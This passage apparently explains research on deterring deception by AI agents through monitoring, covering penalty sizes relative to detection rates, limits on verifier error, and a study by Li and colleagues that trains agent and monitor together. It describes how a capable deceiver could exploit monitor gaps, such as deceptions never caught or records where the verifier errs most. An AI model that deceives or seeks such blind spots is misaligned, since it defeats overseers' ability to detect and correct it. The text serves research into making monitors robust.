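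A monitor can deter deception without catching every instance. In the example, a penalty above 16 points is enough if the monitor catches a quarter of deceptions and its misses don't affect the agent's payoff. At a detection rate of 1%, the penalty has to exceed 400 points. But no penalty will work if the agent can find a deception that the monitor never catches, or if one success would let the agent escape all later consequences.

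The guarantee can survive verifier mistakes if the penalties remain large enough and every score is off by less than c/2 on average, because the correct report then still scores higher than any other. The c/2 limit must hold on every possible record, so a low average error across typical records is not enough. A capable deceiver would look for the records on which the verifier is most wrong. The theory also assumes that the monitor gives the best possible report on every record, which nobody can compute for open-ended language.

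Li and colleagues therefore approximate the solution by training the agent and the monitor together, updating the monitor faster so it can keep up with new deceptions. They tested this on role-playing, question-answering and online-shopping tasks, using models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their method did 26.0% better than the strongest alternatives at reducing deception in role-playing. It also raised the rate of success without deception by 15.3% in question answering and 39.8% in shopping. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one, but these agents are far less capable than the deceivers Yao has in mind.
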